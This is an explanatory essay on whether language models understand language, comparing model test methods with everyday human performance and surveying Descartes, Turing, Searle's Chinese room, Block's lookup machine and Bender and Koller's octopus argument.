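# Human-level language competence and understanding: how everyday human performance sets the bar for machine intelligence

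## What is being judged, and four claims that cannot all be true

Human-level language competence is the ability to use language about as well as people do in everyday life, when they follow conversations, take hints and retell what they have read. Understanding usually means grasping what words mean, not just responding to them correctly. This difference rarely matters among people, because a person who answers sensibly is assumed to have understood. Computer programs now answer sensibly too, and philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about whether to assume the same of them. Much of the disagreement is about the comparison with people rather than about the programs.

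### Language models and how researchers test them

The programs being judged are language models, which are neural networks that developers train to predict text. A neural network is a very large set of simple computing units, with adjustable numerical weights on the connections between them. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common scheme that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". For any run of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the weights, over a huge number of examples, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. To write, the program uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

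This first stage produces what Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call a base model, which continues a text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then turn it into a chat assistant by training it on sample exchanges and on people's rankings of its answers. As Keller and Eisenmann explain, developers give reasoning models further training to write out intermediate tokens, a sort of rough working, before they reply, which improves their results on logic problems.

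Most people use language models only through products that may also search the web or look things up in a database, and these tools can greatly change how we judge the system. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, cites an early system that connected a model to genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a genomics test. Models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

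The training objective shapes a language model but does not fully describe what the model can do, so we have to test the model to find out. Millière and Buckner call it the redescription fallacy to conclude that a model trained to predict tokens does nothing but predict tokens.

There are two main ways to test a model's language. Researchers can put a question to it in a prompt, much as they would with a human volunteer. Or they can skip the question and look at the probabilities. The probability of a sentence *s* in a context *C* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. Researchers usually take the logarithm, which turns a product of very small numbers into a sum:

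$$\log P(s\mid C)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(t_i\mid C,\,t_1,\ldots,t_{i-1})$$

This log probability is a poor guide to whether a single sentence is grammatical, because length and rare words lower it regardless of grammar. So researchers compare two sentences that differ in one respect. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned English subject-verb agreement should give "are" a higher probability than "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) supports this practice with a formal argument that a difference in probability is informative about grammar as long as the two sentences convey nearly the same message.

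The two methods do not always give the same result. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) used three procedures to compare them on stress, the emphasis that can make an answer fit a question or sound odd. In reply to "Who did Phil give a book to?", "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is fine and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is not, although both are good English.

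| Procedure | What the model receives | It gets the item right if |
|---|---|---|
| String probability | The question only | The sentence stressing SENATOR has the higher log probability as a reply |
| Forced choice | The question and both sentences, labelled A and B | It favours the right label, adding up the log probabilities over both orders of the sentences |
| Yes/no | The question and one sentence at a time | It favours "yes" for the good sentence and "no" for the bad one, again on the summed log probabilities |

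Pasternak tested seventeen models, with between 600 million and 35 billion weights, on 282 such pairs, marking the stress in eight ways. Every model beat chance when scored by string probability. The larger models still scored slightly above chance without the context, so the pairs themselves contain slight cues to the answer, but not nearly enough to explain the full scores. The small models did much worse when he asked them directly. Prompting worked better as models grew, and in the larger models of Google's Gemma 4 family, this forced choice beat string probability by a wide margin. He attributes this to models seldom writing stressed words unprompted, so that they assign both sentences a low probability. As he predicted, marking the stress with random punctuation, which models are unlikely to write, lowered string-probability scores proportionally more than forced-choice scores.

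These models are small and far weaker than the strongest of late 2026, but their scores matter less than the mismatch between them. The same model can look ignorant on one test and competent on another. Pasternak suggests that the two methods may measure different abilities, loosely like speaking and comprehending. Anyone who says that models do or don't use language as well as people has therefore already picked a test, usually prompting, because nobody can measure token probabilities in a person.

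Millière and Buckner report that the best models converse fluently on virtually any topic, reliably pass short Turing tests, and have matched or outperformed people on benchmarks in graduate-level science, programming and professional exams. Keller and Eisenmann point to gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and models have improved a good deal since. Models also pick up much of what people leave unsaid. In an example from *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), someone praises a colleague only for always being on time, and a model can infer that the speaker may not think highly of the colleague. Linguists call this pragmatic inference, which means drawing a conclusion from context that goes beyond the literal words.

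### Ordinary speech as the bar

People compared machines with ordinary speakers long before computers existed. In Part V of the *Discourse on Method* (1637), René Descartes imagined machines that looked and moved like human bodies, and proposed two tests for telling them from real people. The first was language. A machine might cry out when touched in a particular place, but he thought it could never put words together in different ways to answer whatever people might say to it, which even the least intelligent person can do. The second was action. Descartes accepted that a machine might do some things better than we do, as a clock does in measuring time, but argued that it would fail at others, because it needs a separate arrangement of parts for each action, while reason can be used in any situation.

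Descartes deliberately set a low bar, because he wanted a test that every human being would pass and every animal and machine would fail. He stressed how little reason it takes to speak, and added that people born deaf and mute invent signs of their own. He wrote that magpies and parrots pronounce words, but not "so as to show that they understand what they say". This assumes that apt speech does show understanding. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) interprets him as holding that the apt use of words or other signs is the only reliable outward indication of thought. Descartes was sure that no machine could use language this way, so he did not have to say what would follow if one did.

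Alan Turing, the British mathematician and computing pioneer, took up the case that Descartes had ruled out. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The messages are typed so that voices and looks give nothing away. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. Turing expected that in about fifty years an "average interrogator" would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. He meant success to count in a machine's favour, but he did not treat failure as decisive, because a machine might think in a way quite unlike ours and play badly. He argued that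 this worry would not arise if a machine did play well.

Turing's average person is the judge. The people the program is compared with are easier to overlook, particularly when someone just chats with a model and no human rival takes part. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, argues that a comparison still takes place. An ordinary user in a friendly conversation tacitly compares the program with other ordinary people, whereas an expert looking for weaknesses compares it with an ideally intelligent human. A program can therefore pass with the user and fail with the expert.

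Turing's best-known reply was to a Professor Jefferson, who held that a machine would have to write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing answered that by this standard nobody could be sure that other people think either, since the only way to know that a man thinks would be to be that man. In practice, people adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks" instead of arguing the point. He added that examiners already use a version of his game, the viva voce, or oral exam, to find out whether a student really understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his imagined viva, the examiner asks the author of a sonnet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in its first line, and the author replies that it wouldn't scan.

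The polite convention shifts the burden to anyone who demands more of a machine than of a stranger on the telephone, who must give a reason for the difference. It does not prove that everyone thinks, and it does not automatically cover machines.

### The four claims

Suppose a woman reads a newspaper story about a town that has put off repairing its bridge because the contractor went bankrupt. She sums it up correctly in three sentences. A language model, given the same story, produces a summary just as good. A reader who sees both says that the woman understood the story and the model did not. It is a natural thing to say, and plenty of people would say it. But the case brings together four claims, each of them widely held:

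1. Everyday language use justifies saying that ordinary people understand.
2. Models use language at least as well as ordinary people.
3. The same performance justifies the same verdict, whoever produces it.
4. We are not justified in saying that models understand.

Performance here means how well a system's behaviour meets a task's standard of success on a given occasion. If everyday language use is good enough grounds for crediting people with understanding, the woman's summary and the rest of her ordinary talk justify saying that she understands. If models do at least as well, the model's output meets the standard that hers met. If the same performance justifies the same verdict, we are also justified in saying that the model understands. The last claim contradicts this, so anyone who accepts any three of the claims has to reject the remaining one.

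The derivation depends on two assumptions. The first is that a better performance never counts for less than a worse one, which is needed because models may do better than people, not merely as well. The second is that "language use" means the same thing throughout. If we credit the woman with understanding partly because we watched her drive the long way round to avoid the bridge, then a written summary is only part of her performance, and the model has not matched all of it.

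"Understand" also has to keep one meaning across the claims. Lin distinguishes functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied, experiential understanding that people have, and credits models with a good deal of functional understanding in bounded domains but no experiential understanding. If "understand" has the functional sense in the claim about people and the experiential sense in the claim about models, the two claims are consistent, but only because they are about different things. Someone who resolves the contradiction this way still has to say which kind of understanding the woman's summary was evidence for.

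All four claims concern what we are justified in saying. A model might understand even if nobody had good grounds to say so, and a verdict based on good grounds might still be wrong.

### Four ways out

The reader could stop crediting the woman with understanding the story. Perhaps she skimmed it and shuffled its phrases. Taken to its extreme, this doubt becomes the solipsism that Turing described, and he did not believe that even Jefferson wanted to hold that view. The weaker claim that people sometimes correctly repeat what they have not understood is more plausible, and examiners act on it whenever they hold a viva.

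The reader could also deny that the model matched the woman. When we say that someone understands, we are partly predicting what else they can do. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) observes that in people, one display of competence is a largely reliable sign of others. So the woman can presumably also say who in the town will be angry about the delay. A model that wrote the summary but failed to answer that question would not have matched her. Descartes argued this way long before language models existed, and critics do so now when they point out that a superficial rewording can make a model's performance collapse. Keller and Eisenmann reply that human abilities also come in degrees and vary from person to person, so failing one kind of task does not show that an ability is missing altogether.

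A third option is to accept that the summaries are equally good but deny that they are equally good evidence. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made this kind of argument in *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?* (Quanta Magazine, 2021). Models at the time scored about 97 per cent, roughly the human level, on a test of working out what pronouns refer to. She doubted that they understood the sentences, because a model can get "The sports car passed the mail truck because it was going faster" right merely by associating sports cars with speed. Those models are now outdated, but the argument does not depend on their age. However, it tends to turn into the previous option. Mitchell also cited a follow-up test in which models had to get both the "faster" and "slower" versions of a sentence right. They did much worse than people, so the performances were not equal to begin with.

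The philosopher John Searle would not need any such follow-up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, his Chinese room thought experiment is meant to show that running a program could never produce real understanding, however good the answers. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained on text alone never learns the link between words and the world that meaning requires.

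The remaining option is to credit the model with understanding. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill did so in 2022, arguing that a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, and that text is full of evidence about those relations. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* argues that Searle's complaint that computers do not connect words to meaning was arguably true of the programs of 1980 but is false of language models. Popescu-Belis (2026), in *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language*, thinks that models may understand language "in their own ways", and notes that people often make errors too.

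Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) make a more guarded case in *Deflating Deflationism*. They borrow an example from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. After a lifetime of letters from a pen-pal, we would infer that he had a mind without needing to meet him, so it would be arbitrary not to infer the same of a machine that wrote the same letters just because it is a machine. They treat this inference as a default that evidence can overturn, either by showing that the machine's abilities fail to carry over to new cases or by better explaining where its behaviour comes from. They think neither approach has yet produced a conclusive argument. They would attribute knowledge and beliefs to models on these terms, but they urge much more caution about consciousness.

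## Thought experiments in which right answers come without understanding

Philosophers and linguists have used thought experiments to meet the burden that Turing's polite convention places on sceptics about machines. They imagine something that gives good answers but seems to understand nothing once we know how it produces them. Three of these cases still shape the debate about language models.

### Searle's Chinese room

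By the late 1970s, Roger Schank's group at Yale had a program that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate it, but the program could work out that he didn't, because it had a stored outline of what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers held that a program like this literally understands the story. Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, called their position strong AI and tried to refute it for every possible program, not just Schank's.

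John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing, which he cannot read. People outside pass in a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to the first, and then a third, with rules for which symbols to hand back. He tells the symbols apart only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the three batches are background knowledge, a story and questions about it, and the symbols he hands back are answers. Eventually the rules and his skill in following them become so good that his answers look just like a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories in the normal way. To the people outside, his answers in both languages are equally good, but he understands only the English.

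The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the core of the argument in three steps:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

A program manipulates symbols purely by their form (syntax), and Searle also held, more generally, that this is never enough to give them meaning (semantics). This premise extends his argument from Schank's program to language models, which work on different principles.

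Most critics agree that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, but deny that this settles the matter. According to the systems reply, he is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the stored symbols and the scratch paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know which symbols meant "hamburger". If he doesn't understand, Searle argued, the system can't either, because it is just a part of him.

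That last step is doubtful, because a part can do things that the whole person cannot. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jack Copeland points out that modules in our brains solve the tensor equations we need to catch a cricket ball, which few of us could solve ourselves. So something in the man might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle considered a version of this objection in which the man has one subsystem for English and another for Chinese. He replied that the two are not remotely alike, since the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. He added that if taking in symbols and giving out the right ones were enough for understanding, we would have to say that the stomach understands, because we can also describe digestion as information processing.

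The stomach example is a good reason not to attribute understanding to everything that has inputs and outputs. But Searle's description of the Chinese subsystem repeats how things seem to the man, and his critics deny that the man is the one who has to understand. The philosopher David Cole developed this objection by imagining a fuller conversation. Schank's program handled a few questions about restaurants, whereas a room that could pass for a Chinese speaker would have to answer "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not be Searle's, because his own memories and opinions would play no part in them. Cole and Ned Block, another philosopher, conclude that the man who has memorised the rules would be more like a case of multiple personality, with an English speaker and a Chinese speaker in one head. We could then learn nothing about the Chinese speaker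 from the English speaker's ignorance. The physicist Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that a person's calculations could produce an understanding that never reaches that person's own consciousness. The idea is certainly odd, and Cole's argument doesn't prove that a second understander exists, but it does show that we cannot infer from the man's ignorance that nobody understands.

Much may depend on what the rules contain, which Searle left vague. In *Verbal parity*, the blogger Philosophy Bear combines the systems reply with one credited there to the philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson. On this view, understanding depends on whether the system contains a model of how things in the world relate to one another, in the sense of "model" used in weather forecasting. Parts of the program correspond to parts of the world and stand in corresponding relations, especially causal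 ones, and the program's inputs and outputs connect to those things in the right way. A room that worked out its answers from such a model would understand Chinese, though its operator would not. If the operator memorised the model, perhaps as abstract shapes that she moved around in her mind, she would create a second person whose thoughts she couldn't read.

Searle would not accept this, because to the operator the model is only more symbols. He gave the same answer to the suggestion of putting the computer in a robot with a camera and arms, since the camera's signals would be more meaningless symbols to the man inside. This answer again treats the operator's point of view as decisive. Nonzero makes a related objection, arguing that the manuals in Searle's room only convert one string of symbols into another, whereas training gives a language model a map of how words relate in meaning,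 which it uses to produce its replies. Whether language models really contain anything like such a map is an empirical question that the thought experiment cannot answer.

The argument also has to allow that people understand. Paul and Patricia Churchland objected that none of the neurons in a person's brain understands English, although the whole brain does. If a system could understand only when the part doing the processing understood, nobody would understand anything. Searle avoids this result by adding the premise that brains produce understanding through their biological and chemical powers, which nothing acquires just by running the right program. He allowed that Martians, or a suitable artefact, might have equivalent powers, but held that a simulation would not. To illustrate this, he imagined the man turning valves in a set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in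 a Chinese speaker's brain. The right answers come out, but Searle said that neither the man nor the pipes understand them. Since the pipes have the same formal structure as a brain that does understand, something about the brain's physical powers has to make the difference. Searle did not say what it is, and he assumed from the start that people understand.

To the objection that we know other people's minds only through their behaviour, Searle replied that the question is what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know it. That reply is fair if the topic is what understanding is, but the four claims are about what we are justified in saying. On that question, Searle accepted performance as evidence but held that knowledge of the mechanism can override it. He wrote that if a robot's behaviour matched a person's over a wide range, we would find it rational and even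 irresistible to credit it with a mind, as long as we knew nothing more. We would change our minds on learning that a formal program explained everything it did.

### Block's lookup machine

Searle's case depends on what it is like to be the man in the room. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block (1981) described a machine with nobody inside, whose workings are so simple that they leave little to argue about. He argued against a definition he constructed from Turing's test, according to which conversational intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks. By "intelligence" he meant having any thought or reason, not being cleverer than someone else. A machine without thought presumably doesn't understand what it types either.

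A person can type only so many sentences in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is enormous but finite. Block imagined a team of programmers who list every conversation in which everything one party says is sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would have said. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one and types the next line. When the judge replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. A simpler version arranges the conversations as a tree, with a branch for everything the judge might say and one prepared reply on each branch.

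The argument then runs as follows:

1. The machine can respond sensibly to anything a judge might type in an hour.
2. The machine has no intelligence, because it only looks up replies that other people thought of.
3. So the capacity to respond sensibly is not enough for intelligence.

Block argued that if engineers built a machine that could learn and solve problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence does not belong to the parents. He was answering the objection that every program's intelligence belongs to its programmers. But when the lookup machine makes a good pun, it is because someone on the team thought of that pun for that moment. Block added in a note that the underlying problem is that looking things up is too elementary a process, not that the replies are copied, so a table that came about by cosmic accident would be just as mindless.

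The machine's obvious weakness is its size. Suppose the judge has *N* possible remarks at each turn and speaks *k* times. The tree needs a reply for every possible run of remarks, which comes to

$$N+N^2+\cdots+N^k\approx N^k$$

Block started from the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical twenty-word sentences. He supposed, quite arbitrarily, that 10<sup>15</sup> of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. That gives (10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>100</sup>, or 10<sup>1500</sup>, possible conversations. The tree is smaller because only the judge's fifty remarks create branches. The right-hand column below shows the result if the judge has only a thousand possible remarks at each turn.

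| Remarks by the judge | Replies stored, with 10<sup>15</sup> possible remarks per turn | Replies stored, with 1,000 possible remarks per turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10<sup>15</sup> | 10<sup>3</sup> |
| 5 | 10<sup>75</sup> | 10<sup>15</sup> |
| 6 | 10<sup>90</sup> | 10<sup>18</sup> |
| 27 | 10<sup>405</sup> | 10<sup>81</sup> |
| 50 | 10<sup>750</sup> | 10<sup>150</sup> |

The observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Even with one reply stored on each atom, the larger tree would run out of room at the judge's sixth remark, and the smaller one at the twenty-seventh. Because the larger tree allows 10<sup>15</sup> possible remarks per turn, a store 10<sup>15</sup> times as big would last only one more turn.

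Block replied that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition and a single conceivable exception refutes a definition. This seems right. He was less convincing when he argued that something similar might even be physically possible. He suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible, so that the tapes would fit in a space the size of a head. He also pointed out that people in long tests get bored, misread questions and ramble, so a machine that did only as well as most people could manage with a smaller tree and some tricks like those of ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords and turning them into questions. But he admitted that such tricks only postpone the combinatorial explosion.

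Block's machine shows that understanding does not consist in giving sensible answers, but it does not show that sensible answers are poor evidence of understanding. A footprint in the snow might conceivably form by chance, yet it is still very good evidence that someone walked past. Similarly, Block's machine could give sensible answers in principle, but nobody who has a long, open conversation with a real system could be talking to it. The largest model in Pasternak's tests had 35 billion weights, far fewer than the 10<sup>15</sup> opening remarks in Block's calculation, so such a model is not looking up whole conversations.

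It doesn't follow that the model understands, since there are many ways to produce a reply besides looking it up or understanding the question. Block also imagined a computer that predicts what you would type by calculating the path of every particle in your body. It needs no giant table, and he thought it arguably has no intelligence, though he admitted he had not made the full case. A defender of the systems reply would probably say that such a complete simulation does think.

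Performance can also mislead in cases that could really happen. In another of Block's examples, a man named Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once, with white against one and black against the other, and relays each one's moves to the other. His play looks brilliant in both games, though he may know hardly any chess. A lookup table is also feasible when a test is short and its questions are predictable. Right answers are therefore much better evidence of understanding when nobody could have prepared them in advance.

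Block was not sure what he would say if people turned out to work like his machine. If "intelligence" refers to whatever goes on inside people, he would have to admit that the machine is intelligent too. But he thought the suggestion that people work this way was facetious, since nobody could seriously believe that someone long ago recorded his critics' objections and put them in their brains. The table would also be too large to fit in a skull, as it would be for a computer. The point about neurons does not undermine his argument either, because he judged the machine mindless on the grounds that its processing as a whole is too simple, not because some part of it fails to understand. In a note, he disagreed with Searle on this point and held that some systems in which little people shuffle symbols would be intelligent.

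Block's verdict on the machine does apply to people who use the same method. Someone with a photographic memory could carry on a brilliant philosophical conversation by reciting lines that a team of philosophers had prepared. Block said that the brilliance would belong to the philosophers. Turing's examiner suspects something similar of a student who has learnt an answer parrot fashion.

### The octopus and the bear

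Searle and Block both start from a system that answers as well as a person. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, doubted that a system trained only on text could get that far. They defined form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth, and meaning as a relation between forms and something outside language. Formally, it is a set of pairs,

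$$M\subseteq E\times I$$

where *E* contains expressions and *I* contains communicative intents, the things that people use expressions to get across. To understand an expression is to recover the intent behind it. The argument runs:

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic forms and something outside language.
2. A language model, as they use the term, learns from forms alone.
3. Forms alone do not carry enough information for a learner to work out that relation.
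4. So a language model cannot learn meaning.

In a 2020 thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on land, but it is very good at spotting patterns, and it learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and takes B's place in the conversation.

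The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut is, but B used to answer similar messages with praise, so it replies, "Cool idea, great job!" A is satisfied, but only because she makes sense of the reply herself. Later, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for help in making a weapon. According to Bender and Koller, the octopus's response here would reveal its lack of understanding. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" when they gave it the bear question.

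GPT-2 is long outdated, and GPT-3 did better within months. *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the debate that followed, reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen coaxed sensible advice about bears out of GPT-3 in 2020. The essay argues that neither result proves much. Developers trained GPT-2 to continue text from the web, so a useless reply may just be a plausible continuation and tells us little about what the model has learned. A good reply may be partly recalled from a park leaflet, whereas the bear was supposed to call for improvisation in a new situation. On this reading, the story illustrates what the octopus's training lacks, and Bender and Koller actually make a much weaker prediction, that some sufficiently sensitive test would expose the octopus. This prediction is hard to refute, because a system that passes one test might always fail another.

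*To Dissect an Octopus* also develops a more basic objection. The octopus only has to send text, so if B's replies follow some pattern, however complicated, a good enough learner should be able to discover it. Bender and Koller answered that people constantly have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This assumes that a learner without meaning can only memorise. Block's arithmetic suggests instead that an octopus that kept up the pretence through years of open conversation could not be relying on memory alone.

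The argument therefore depends on the premise that form does not carry enough information. *Verbal parity* disputes this premise, arguing that patterns among words mirror patterns among things, so a good enough model of the words is also, indirectly, a model of the world. The essay admits that this is too simple, since people write falsehoods, but notes that things mostly behave as usual even in made-up stories, where characters don't walk on the ceiling unless the plot requires it. Piantadosi and Hill's relational view of concepts also supports this view. Bender and Koller granted that models learn a useful "reflection" of meaning, such as which words are similar, but considered it far too weak to help someone build a catapult.

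Bender and Koller also discussed translation programs that researchers had begun to train on separate texts in two languages, without any translations to learn from. If these programs became as accurate as ordinary ones, they wrote, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They then suggested that accurate translation might not require understanding. That may be true, but if we can reclassify each success in this way, the argument rests entirely on its definition of meaning, and no performance could count against it.

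Bender and Koller's argument applies only to systems trained purely on form. They accepted that a system might learn some meaning from text paired with pictures, from pairs of passages labelled with how they are related, or even from computer code that comes with tests of what it should do. Chat assistants learn from people's rankings of their answers as well as text, and Nonzero points out that some can name an apple in front of a phone's camera. Searle would call the camera's signal more symbols, but for Bender and Koller it could make a difference. So even if their argument is sound, it does not show that the assistants most people use have learned no meaning.

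It doesn't threaten people's understanding either, at least not directly. Bender and Koller cited evidence that children need more than exposure to language. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and toddlers learn a word more readily when they and the speaker are attending to the same object. A person has eyes and hands and does encounter coconuts, so it doesn't matter here that a neuron receives only signals from other cells.

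Individual words are a harder case. Many people have only read about bears, and we don't normally conclude that they don't know what "bear" means. Bender and Koller could reply that these readers have met dogs and been frightened, and that their reading builds on this. That sounds right, but it means that people can learn unfamiliar words from text that uses familiar ones. The disagreement is then about how much contact with the world a learner needs before it can learn other meanings from text. The octopus doesn't help to settle that, because it has no such contact.

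### What is left of the evidence from right answers

Searle and Block challenge the claim that the same performance justifies the same verdict, no matter who or what performs. Bender and Koller mainly challenge the claim that models use language as well as people, by predicting that the models will eventually fail.

Together, the cases show that giving right answers is not the same as understanding. They also make it reasonable to change a verdict after learning how something produces its answers, as anyone would after catching Jones relaying moves. The same performance can still justify the same verdict as a default, as Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues propose, but other evidence can overturn it. Searle himself would have started from that default with his robot. To overturn it for a particular language model, a critic has to find something about that model's workings or training that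 would also count against a person. None of the thought experiments does this, because none describes how an actual model works. Which discoveries would count depends on what it is to grasp a meaning.

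## What it would be to grasp a meaning

Philosophers disagree about what it takes to grasp a meaning. The main candidates are an ability, an internal model of the subject, contact with the world, and a conscious experience.

Someone has put up a sign beside a frozen lake: "The ice will not hold you." The words are simple, but a reader has to grasp that "hold" here means to support a person's weight, and that the sentence is a warning, although it has the form of a prediction.

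Four hypothetical readers are given the sentence "The ice will not hold you." The first is a skater who has walked on ice all her life. The second is an islander who has read about frozen lakes but has never seen ice. The third, a man blind from birth, reads a Braille version that adds a colour, "The grey ice will not hold you" (greyness is a common sign that water has weakened the ice). The fourth is a language model, which receives the sentence in a prompt.

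### Understanding as an ability

On this account, to understand a sentence is to be able to do an open-ended range of things with it, such as paraphrasing it, explaining it, drawing consequences from it and acting on it. Ludwig Wittgenstein pointed out in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that the word "understands" works much like "can". Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), called understanding "a part of knowing how". In one of his examples, someone who knows how to tie a clove hitch can also correct a pupil's attempt and work out from a botched knot which step went wrong. Ryle thought that following what another person does or says draws on the same knowledge as doing it oneself. The skater shows that she understands the sign by staying off the ice, telling a child why, and working out that the ice might hold a duck but won't hold the child's father.

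The philosopher Alison Hills gives a more exact account of understanding why something is so. Someone could learn by rote that the ice will break because it is thin, and have the right reason without being able to do anything with it. To understand, in Hills's view, is to have the relationship between the fact and its reason under one's control. A person who has that control can give the explanation, do the same in similar cases, and draw the conclusion on being told the reason. So the natural test is a question that nobody has prepared for, such as whether it would help to lie flat. (It might, because lying flat spreads the weight.)

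Ryle thought that understanding comes in degrees, as when an ordinary chess player partly follows a champion's strategy. He also denied that it requires the ability to explain. A well-trained sailor boy can tie complicated knots and spot bad ones, yet be unable to say how to tie them. A test that asked only for explanations would therefore fail some people who understand. It would suit a language model, which can explain at length why ice is dangerous but has no body and so cannot show understanding by staying off it.

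By this standard the skater understands the sign. The islander very nearly does too, though she might not recognise the sound of ice about to give way. The blind man can do everything except pick out the grey ice by eye. Current language models easily answer questions like the one about lying flat, so they understand the sign to a considerable degree, at least as far as words can show.

Block's lookup machine is the hardest case for this account, because it can say anything an understanding person could say, yet hardly anyone believes it understands. Ryle offers a possible answer, since he held that an intelligent performer stays alert to mistakes and learns along the way, which a table of prepared replies does not do. But this answer excludes the machine because of how it produces its replies, so what the machine can do is no longer enough to decide whether it understands.

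### Competence without comprehension

In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett applied the phrase "competence without comprehension" to termites, which build elaborate mounds although no termite has a plan of the mound, and to Turing's computer, which does arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is. He argued that evolution and computing both reverse the order we tend to assume, in which comprehension comes first and makes competence possible, as an architect understands a building before anyone lays a brick. People often use the phrase more narrowly, as a verdict on language models.

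Dennett also held that comprehension itself consists only of competences, built up by degrees. The phrase therefore gives little support to a critic who grants that a model can do everything an understanding person can do but still insists that something is missing. On Dennett's view, we should find out which competences a system has.

Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, distinguish between formal and functional competence in language use. Formal competence is the set of abilities needed to produce and comprehend a particular language. English speakers know, for example, that "blick" could be an English word and "bnick" could not, and that "a beautiful five days" is fine although "a days" is not. Functional competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world, which also requires reasoning, general knowledge,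 tracking a situation and working out what other people have in mind. A reader needs formal competence to see how the words on a sign warning of thin ice fit together, and functional competence to realise that the ice would break and that whoever wrote the sign wants people to stay off it.

The evidence for this division comes from human brains. A network of areas, usually in the left frontal and temporal lobes, responds when people read, hear or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, reason logically or read computer code. People with global aphasia have lost nearly all their ability to speak or to follow speech, yet some can still play chess, do sums, reason about cause and effect, and handle complicated social situations. Semantic dementia, a degenerative disease, has roughly the opposite effect. Patients can still speak but have trouble with general knowledge, such as the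 usual colour of a pumpkin, even when the test uses pictures instead of words.

Mahowald and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't infer good thinking from good language, or bad language from bad thinking. Everyday language use may well justify saying that people understand, but understanding doesn't always show in speech. A person with aphasia who has almost no language left can still understand that thin ice is dangerous.

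The brain evidence shows that people can have one competence without the other, but it establishes less about machines, because a network that learns from text may organise itself differently. Mahowald and colleagues accept that models could in principle acquire much functional competence from language alone. They found it patchy in GPT-3 and GPT-4, but newer models have since replaced those. Their division also differs from Bender and Koller's contrast between form and meaning, because Mahowald and colleagues count word meanings, and the way these combine in a sentence, as part of formal competence.

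Even formal competence may work differently in models. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes an experiment by Jang and colleagues in which people and models rated sentences for naturalness, sometimes after seeing a picture. The picture made little difference to people's ratings but moved the models' ratings towards the middle of the scale. Lappin suggests that people, unlike models, filter out the picture.

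### Understanding as an internal model

The internal-model account builds on Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's reply to Searle. On this account, a system understands a subject if it contains a model that mirrors how things in the subject are related and that model helps produce what the system says and does. To test whether a system meets these conditions, researchers have to examine its internal workings.

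Psychologists have long held that readers build a situation model, a mental layout of who is where, what they want and what causes what. Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2025) argue in *What does it mean to understand language?* that the brain's language areas can't do this alone. These areas respond as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sensible sentence about walking a dog. The researchers infer that the language areas supply only shallow understanding, knowledge of how people talk about things. They propose that deep understanding requires these areas to export information to regions that model minds, objects and places.

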